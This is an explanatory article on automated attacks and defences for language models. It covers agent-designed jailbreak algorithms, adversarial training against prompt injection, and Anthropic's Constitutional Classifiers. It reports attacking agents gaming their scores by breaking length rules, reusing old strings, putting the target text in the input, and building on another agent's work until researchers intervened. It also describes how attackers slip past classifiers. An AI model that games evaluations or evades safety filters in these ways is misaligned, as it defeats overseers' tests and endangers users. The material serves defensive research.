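Panfilov and colleagues argue that attacks by such agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that no one can credibly call a defence robust if it fails. Their case is good because an agent does the tuning that researchers tend to skip when they test their own defences. The *Claudini* agents also automated at least part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do.

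The agent-written methods need white-box access, so a defence could fail this test and still stop most people who attack a hosted chatbot. Some of the attacks might fail even for someone who has the weights, because the search handled tokens directly and some of the strings it found may turn into different tokens when typed as text. The strings that beat the safety classifier were also mostly unreadable, so a filter for improbable text might catch them, at least until the attacker tuned the search to avoid it.

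Agents can also do this kind of research without access to the weights. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an agent study two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three Chinese models. Before designing an attack, the agent had to write down why it should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. It kept only explanations that repeated tests confirmed. With one attempt at each unseen task, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method.

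That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max to discover their attacks. The benchmarks' own published attacks, with no search, averaged about 37% across the same tests and did slightly better than the agent on one of the three benchmarks.

Panfilov and colleagues also found no fundamentally new ideas in the agents' algorithms, which mostly recombined published ones. This hardly weakens the case for a minimum test, since a defence isn't robust if a new combination of known ideas can break it. But it does limit what passing the test would prove, because an agent that only recombines old attacks may miss a weakness that only a new kind of attack would expose.

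The small test sets are a lesser problem. The differences between 32 and 19 successes on 40 requests, and between 50 and 41 on 50 instructions, are too large to put down to chance. But the exact rates are uncertain. With 32 successes in 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

The agents' habit of gaming the score is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on them as testers. After about 95 versions in one run against the safety classifier, Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements. It began to use strings longer than the rules allowed, search for lucky random starting points and reuse strings from earlier runs. The loss on the practice request fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the attacks got no better on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-token task within eight attempts, which was to put the wanted text in the input. In another run, it found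 a Claude agent's work on the same computers and started to build on it. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

The agents worked alone most of the time, but people had to watch for cheating and sometimes step in. A developer who looked only at the score could see a steep improvement that came from cheating and learn nothing about the defence. The developer could also overestimate the defence, because an agent that uses its budget on shortcuts may never find an attack that works.

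The test also has no fixed difficulty, because it depends on the attacking model. A defence that survived GLM-5.1 would have faced weaker attacks than an old method with good settings could produce. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same thing in their tests of Gemini 4 Argon. *AgentDyn* (2026), the source of one of the benchmarks Mao and colleagues used, reports that hand-designed adaptive attacks on three leading models of 2025 succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time, and concludes that attacks had fallen behind defences. A "minimum bar" would therefore have to specify the attacking model and its budget, and researchers would have to raise it as models improve.

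Surviving an agent's attacks doesn't show that a defence works, because even a very strong attacker can miss some mistakes in testing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence whose measured benefit depended on which text the defence could read during scoring. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in either three of four cases or none, depending on that text. A stronger attack would not have exposed the error.

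Some defences survive automated adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark, tests ten defences with prompt injections generated for each one. Five of them had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against four of those five, but not against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use.

### Breaking defences in other people's code

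The *Claudini* agents had working code for every earlier method and a score that responded to every small change, but attack researchers usually start with less. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 defences for image classifiers, the kind of defence that researchers had been breaking by hand for a decade. Real code from published research was used for 51 of them. The other 24 came from a self-study course whose creators had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse. The agent had to alter 1,000 pictures within the usual limits, and a defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

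In the first version, from March 2025, success on the simplified exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 21% of them, along with 54% of the exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 75% of them, but broke only 13% of the real defences.

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported higher rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and several agents combined broke 37% and 87%.

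Many of the failures had little to do with how good the defence was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form. It could calculate gradients for 22 of those, and broke 11. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that release didn't have. Coding agents have improved a lot since 2025, so the 37% probably understates what current ones could do.

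A defence could also pass the proposed minimum test without deserving to if the agent couldn't get the defence's code to work, so the creators would have to supply code that runs.

### What cheaper attacks change for defenders

Until recently, a weak defence could keep its reputation because researchers had little reason to attack it. Carlini and colleagues note that academics don't usually consider breaking one defence a research contribution, so attack papers tend to target eight or more at a time. In their 2025 tests, using an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Trying to break all 75 defences would cost about $280 at the higher price. A published defence with working code may now lose its credibility once somebody spends a few dollars and a few days attacking it.

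Test results also go out of date when the model changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model with no human expert involved, and found failures in every model within days. Robustness to the same attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in Fable 5.1, and the weak points changed too. A company that upgrades even to a minor version can't rely on the previous version's results, and cheaper testing makes it more reasonable to expect a new test for each version.

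Open weights give an attacker everything the *Claudini* methods need, and the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have. This matters even to a company with a closed main model if its filter is an open-weight classifier. The attacker can test attacks on their own copy of the filter and send only those that work, although the company's own policy text, which the attacker may not know, could make some of them fail.

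It is less clear how much practising on an open model helps an attacker against a different, closed one. The gradient attacks that Hofer and colleagues tried rarely transferred to GPT-5. But Kachman (2026) found in *David vs. Goliath* that an attacking model trained against an open-weight agent also worked on a closed Gemini model more than half the time. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks from small open models that worked directly on leading systems. Attacks in ordinary language may transfer better than strings tuned to one model's gradients.

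University groups and small companies can now afford tests that once required a team of specialists. The *Claudini* agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run used five data-centre graphics processors. The GPT-5.5 agent took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take roughly 32 hours. The final tests on the larger models needed more powerful hardware. Large-scale human testing is still expensive. In October 2026 the security firm Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes to people who could jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

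Attackers pay the same low prices, and Kimi's results suggest they don't need a closed model from a leading American company. Panfilov and colleagues released their code and all the methods the agents found. They see limited potential for serious misuse because the methods require white-box access, and argue that secrecy would mainly help attackers who would find the weaknesses anyway. Developers have the advantage that they can run the same agents before release and fix the weaknesses they find.

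Agents can also help with defence. Mao and colleagues used their agent's explanations to repair the conditions that had made the attacks possible. The repairs reduced attack success on one benchmark by 41 points and beat the best general-purpose defence by 14 points. *CAITLYN* (2026) goes further and has a language model write new defences against injection attacks, with ordinary code checking each defence before use.

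In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a defender's version of the *Claudini* task. The agents searched the literature, proposed ways to train a model out of a fault such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, and tried to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a public benchmark doesn't change when a new defence appears, so a good score on one is weak evidence that a model can resist adaptive attacks.

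## Adversarial training against an automated attacker

A developer can use a program to find attacks and then train a model to resist them. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed in the retest by Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers soon found injections that the training data hadn't covered. Developers can instead have an automated attacker keep producing new attacks, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both done to harden commercial models. The result depends on which attacks the attacker finds, and a university study from November 2026 suggests that finding more attacks doesn't always help.

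### The min–max problem

Researchers write adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ].

Here x is an ordinary input, such as a user's request together with the emails the agent must read, and δ is whatever the attacker adds to it. θ stands for the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x + δ) measures how badly a model with those weights behaves on the altered input. The inner max over δ picks the addition that gives the highest loss for that model and input. E averages this loss over many inputs, and the outer min over θ searches for the weights that make the average as small as possible. Because the max is inside the min, every change to the weights requires a new search for attacks, which training on a fixed list of attacks omits.

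Researchers first used the method on small image classifiers, where δ is a slight change to each pixel and following gradients quickly produces a damaging one. For an agent, δ is text inserted into an email or a web page, so the plus sign means insertion, and there are far too many possible texts to try. Developers must replace the true maximum with the loss under the worst attack that a search can find, which is never higher and may be much lower. A model can reach zero loss in training and still fail against an attack that the search never tried.

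The choice of L decides how useful the trained agent will be. If L counted only injections that the agent obeyed, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, avoid this with the reward

r = u × (1 − a).

Here u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and a is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The agent earns the reward only if it completes the user's task and ignores the injection. L is 1 − r. Jailbreaks are easier for a model to handle because refusing is a correct answer.

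### The training loop for agents

The developer starts with simulated pairs of user and attacker tasks, like those in AgentDojo. An attacker model writes a batch of injections for one task, and the agent runs once with each. The attacker's reward is 1 for an injection that works and 0 for one that fails. A common training method called GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the batch:

A = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

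Suppose two of eight injections work. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the attacker more likely to write texts like the two that worked. If all eight fail, every score is the same and the attacker learns nothing, which becomes a problem once the agent is hard to attack.

The developer saves the injections that worked and trains the agent on them, mixed with clean tasks. In the full version of the method, the attacker then attacks the newly trained agent and the process repeats.

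This reward doesn't depend on whether an injection is new, so an attacker that has found one trick can earn the full reward by using it on every task. OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

### A larger collection that gave no better protection

He et al. tested whether the attacker that finds the most attacks also provides the best training data. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33%.

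They then trained copies of the models on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the agent learned to act, with the injection present, as the undefended agent had acted without it. In reinforcement learning, the agent chose its own actions and received the reward r. The test used 40 AgentDojo task pairs that were held out from training. The three attacks were ChatInject, which is a ready-made set of injections, and two searches with up to about 250 tries per pair. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 40, on which the best of the three attacks succeeded. The last column is for the researchers' own attacker.

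| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In the first row, surprisingly, the agent trained on two thirds more attacks lost 19 pairs, while the other lost only 11. In the remaining rows the two published attackers differ by one or two pairs, once in PISmith's favour. On Llama their collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows provide little evidence about whether a larger collection helps. A gap as wide as 19 to 11 would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in ten. The results are therefore weak evidence that PISmith's larger collection did harm, but better evidence that thousands of extra attacks on Qwen3-4B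 brought no dependable benefit.

### Many wordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues' explanation is that the extra attacks were mostly rewordings. Both published attackers had some incentive to vary their output, but only in wording. PISmith's bonus for unpredictable word choice shrinks once its attacks start to work. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker met a variety target by changing capital letters, rephrasing, or putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

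To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model read each successful injection and write a short account of how it diverted the agent. One such technique is to pretend that the user's task is already finished. They turned the accounts into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are close, and set these side by side in a table X. They then looked for a short dictionary D of basic techniques by minimising

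½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

Γ records how much of each basic technique goes into each account. The first term is the squared error from approximating the real accounts with combinations of dictionary entries. The second term, weighted by α, penalises accounts that draw on many entries. Different wordings of the same trick should all reduce to the same entry.

Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully each dictionary explained injections that had not been used to build it. On the ChatInject injections, the score for the dictionary built from the injections RL-Hammer found against Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early stages. The dictionary from PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60. These results fit the explanation that a lack of variety is a cause, but nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement,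 and He and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause.

Their remedy is to add a bonus to the attacker's reward:

bonus = s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and E is the grade for how well the current dictionary explains it. A failed injection earns nothing however original it is, so the attacker can't profit from nonsense. A successful copy of a known trick earns almost nothing either. The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals and keeps the old entries, which stops the attacker from cycling back to a technique it has already used.

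*AutoPI* (2026) takes a simpler approach, working through a fixed catalogue of injection techniques. This guarantees varied attacks from the start, but the attacker gets no credit for techniques outside the catalogue.

The bonus didn't make PIPETTE's attacker any less successful. It found 8,299 working injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival attacker, and the agents trained on its injections performed best in every row of the table. But its collection was also the largest on both models, so the agents' better results may come from the quantity of injections rather than their variety. The study doesn't report a test with equally large samples from all three attackers, which would have separated the two effects.

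Microsoft researchers had run into the same problem with jailbreaks in June. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGRPO, a method whose attacker settled on a narrow set of framings as training went on. They tried two published ways of keeping the attacker's word choice varied. One helped slightly but was hard to adjust, and the other did not change the dominant strategy. They concluded that the reward would have to detect new strategies, which PIPETTE's bonus is meant to do.

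### Training the agent to check its actions

PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest email or web page contains an instruction and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. The agent may use outside material as a source of facts for the task, but not as authorisation for a new one. It first trains on examples that the undefended model wrote when prompted to make these checks. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judging model rewards the agent for making them.

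One difficulty is that the reward r is 0 both for an agent that obeys the attacker and for an agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway. These faults need different corrections. During training, however, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The program can therefore compare how likely the agent would be to produce each token y of its response under two opposite hints:

log [ p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to obey it) ].

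Training encourages tokens with positive values, which belong to the user's task, while negative values mark tokens that serve the attacker. The agent gets no hints once it is deployed.

He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B. With the reward r alone, the success rate of ChatInject fell from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token-by-token feedback lowered it to 1.4%, so most of the protection came from the basic training on varied attacks. The additions mattered more for usefulness, raising the share of user tasks the agent finished while under attack from 45.5% with the basic training to 58.1% with everything added.

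The full version completed 63 of 97 clean tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) for the undefended model. This difference is too small to show that the training improved the agent's performance, but it suggests that any loss was small.

### How the trained agents held up

Ready-made AgentDojo attacks succeeded on average less than 0.5% of the time against three of the four models that He and colleagues trained. Against the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, the attacks succeeded 2.24% of the time, down from 47.29%. The team also ran the two searches against three of the models. The table shows the share of the 40 task pairs on which the stronger search succeeded within 248 tries, and includes results for a rival trained defence where one existed for the same model.

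| Model | No added defence | Rival defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

These improvements are large, and those in the last two rows are more convincing because the undefended models were easy to hijack. But the 10% is four successes in 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. The training and test tasks also came from related benchmarks that share tools for email, calendars, files and banking, so the test settings were partly familiar to the agents.

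The attacker was also weak. A four-billion-parameter model wrote the injections using general-purpose instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE, and it learned about the defence only from its failed attempts. An attacker this weak may miss many vulnerabilities, as may the older Gemini models that Kurakin and colleagues used to attack Gemini 4 Argon.

PIPETTE also makes only one pass, in which its attacker works against the undefended model and the agent then trains on the results. He et al. acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. They expect a second pass to be difficult because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from.

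### Training attacker and defender together

AdvGRPO trains the attacker and the defender in repeated turns of ten steps each. It also trains the attacker beforehand so that the defender doesn't win every early exchange. When Bullwinkel and colleagues left out this earlier training, the final defender was less safe on average on all four of their jailbreak tests, though the results varied a lot between runs.

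Training against a stronger attacker also made the defender more robust. The same seven-billion-parameter defender was trained once against an attacker of its own size and once against one twice as large. Before training, 85.9% of the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak collection got a harmful answer from the defender. That fell to 31.7% after training against the smaller attacker and to 21.2% after training against the larger one.

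On another collection, of the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that users once shared, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0% even with the larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range explains this, since it never wrote in that style. All of these are fixed prompts, so the test doesn't show how the defender would fare against someone who adapted to it.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI did

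*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The team wrote varied conversations in which an agent used tools, then ran several search methods to find injections that made the agent leak private data. They used these injections to generate thousands more. For each one, they produced a safe answer by warning the model about private data, and kept the answer only if it did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini on these pairs of attacks and answers, along with further reinforcement learning.

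When the team replayed 1,799 prompts with injections tuned against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. A new search against Gemini 2.5 that wrote its attacks in ordinary language still succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario, compared with nearly 100% in both on Gemini 2.0. For a search that produced strings of odd tokens, the success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% on email and from 98.6% to zero on the calendar. Gemini 2.5 had learned to ignore gibberish much better than plausible sentences. The team pointed out that the replayed attacks alone would have led it to overestimate Gemini 2.5.

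OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker for testing Atlas's browser agent. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning and can test an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns everything the agent thought and did, which outsiders can't see. In one case, the attacker found an email that led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

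The figures came in July 2026, with a much larger attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it in self-play, meaning that the attacker and a group of defending models learned at the same time. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, it had to search for the weakness of the one it faced. OpenAI thus got more varied attacks by varying the defenders, whereas PIPETTE rewards new techniques. No published study compares the two approaches.

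GPT-Red then generated attacks for training GPT-5.6. Against one family of attacks, which disguises the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. In a harder test, the team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, as well as on kinds of task it had not trained on. Its resistance ended between just over 50% and 89% across these tests, so training on weak attacks gave partial protection against strong ones.

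OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that indirect injections against the model succeeded 0.21% of the time, about an eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is an average over attempts rather than targets, and the attacker in the test came from the same GPT-Red programme that OpenAI used to train the model. The jailbreak test is a better check on whether resistance carries over to other attackers, because OpenAI took half of its fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

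### A public contest as an outside check

An automated attacker that a company uses for both training and testing may miss the same weaknesses in both. Testing by people who had no part in the training offers some protection against this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models. They made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

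Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the contest, although Google DeepMind had used adversarial training on that generation of models. The contest didn't include a version of the model without that training, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless. But a buyer who had read only about the improvement over Gemini 2.0 would not have known how the model compared with its competitors.

Wallace and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on GPT-5.6. None worked, though the grader mistakenly counted one as a success. This result has the same weakness as the 18% figure for Gemini, because participants had written the attacks for older models. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks in a copy of the contest, fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. The 20.0% that Schneier quoted for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a different test that allows 15 tries, which is closer to what a patient attacker would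 experience.

Human contests may also understate the danger from automated attackers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the contest scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that people might still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

### What the training costs

Crude adversarial training can make an agent much less useful. In the PIPETTE study, Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of the 97 clean tasks before any training, but only 15 after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. It completed 40 after training with PIPETTE's attacks and full training method, so the loss isn't inevitable. Training may also reduce how many tasks larger models complete while under attack. Under attack from the stronger search, Qwen3.6-27B finished 97.5% of its user tasks without the defence and 90%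 with it.

Training a model to resist jailbreaks can make it refuse more harmless requests. In the AdvGRPO experiments, the original model refused 0.8% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It refused 4.4% after training against the smaller attacker and 11.2% after training against the larger one, though the larger attacker also produced the safer model. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss the increase in refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 lost no general ability through its training with GPT-Red, and says that OpenAI also checked for needless refusals.

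The amount of computing needed depends on the scale of the training. *SafeReview* (2026), which defends an AI reviewer of scientific papers against hidden instructions, ran three rounds that each took about 14 GPU-hours for the attacker and two hours for the defender. A university group can manage that. GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which is more than nearly anyone else has available. Once trained, the defence takes little computing to run. PIPETTE changed the average time per task by less than a second in either direction, while MELON, which runs the agent twice, took two to three times as long as PIPETTE.

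However much computing it uses, the attacker's search only approximates the true maximum in the formula, so developers usually add other defences. In the calendar scenario where the best search had a 94.6% success rate against Gemini 2.5, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private data cut the rate to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% against the older Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, so in this case the warning did far more than the training. But the warning doesn't distinguish between wanted and unwanted sharing, and users sometimes want an agent to share private information. Added safeguards helped less with Claude Opus 4.6, lowering the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

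OpenAI also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, so that an attacker whose injection succeeds despite the training has less to steal.

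## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering a model's inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use safety classifiers to filter its inputs and outputs. The small injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues retested did badly, but Anthropic has put far more work into larger classifiers with the narrower job of detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It published a first version of these Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 and a second in January 2026.

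### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first system. It starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may discuss school chemistry but not the purchase of restricted chemicals. Listing permitted topics helps stop the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

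A model without safety training then writes questions on every subject in the rules, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The team makes more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model write new attacks, and adds ordinary harmless questions from contractors. If a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate the examples again.

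The team trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it, because a chatbot shows its text as it goes along and users would not want to wait for a check at the end. For an answer with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the main part of the loss in training is

−Σ [ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ],

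where pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after the first t tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. The sum runs over every token, so recognising a harmful answer late costs more than recognising it early. Once the classifier is in use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as pₜ passes a threshold.

### The first system under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all of ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

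None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to, but the team traced its answers to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype was also far too strict for commercial use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version with classifiers that needed less computation and rules that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and needed 23.7% more computation than Claude alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks had tested the prototype, not this version. With rules for the full range of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

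Anthropic tested the version that uses less compute on machine-generated jailbreaks. Without classifiers, 86% of them worked on Claude, compared with 4.4% with classifiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper.

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

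These attackers had two advantages that real ones would not. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody who wanted to build a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and updated them once it knew of a weakness.

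### Judging a reply together with its conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking material. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never saw.

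Tricks like these make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The lower capability limits what the attacker gains, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that some disguises weaken the model much less than others, and a patient attacker could look for one of these.

The second version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it. This system took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, so the team looked for ways to avoid using it on every exchange.

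Their answer was a cascade. A cheap first stage checks everything and escalates only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a fraction e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 50, and the first escalates 5% of the traffic. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units, compared with 50 if all traffic went to the second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second-stage check, not a refusal.

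In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages were language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of the traffic. If the first stage again counts as 1 unit, the average was 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage made up 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used much less compute.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual starting point, a linear probe, as logistic regression on the activations of one layer of the model. At token t it computes

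pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b).

Here hₜ is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · hₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ turns it into a probability. With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. A real probe works the same way with many thousands of activations. Training finds the w and b that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones, without changing the language model.

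Probes need little extra computation because they reuse the main model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

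The newer probe does better, partly because it reads all the layers and partly because of how the team trained it. The loss for the 2025 output classifier has a flaw. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. The labels apply to whole answers, so training pushes the estimate for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token's loss the weight

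exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens s in the exchange, and z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score (the total before σ), averaged over the latest 16 tokens. τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for rating the harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless answer. Averaging over 16 tokens also keeps one odd word from stopping an answer.

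On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two combined worked better than either alone.

### The forty-fold saving

The final system uses the probe as its first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For escalated traffic, it bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

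| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's reported 40-fold reduction in computation, from 150 to 3.5, is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of it came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which cut computation to a third by itself, rather than from cascades or probes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the resulting system's extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

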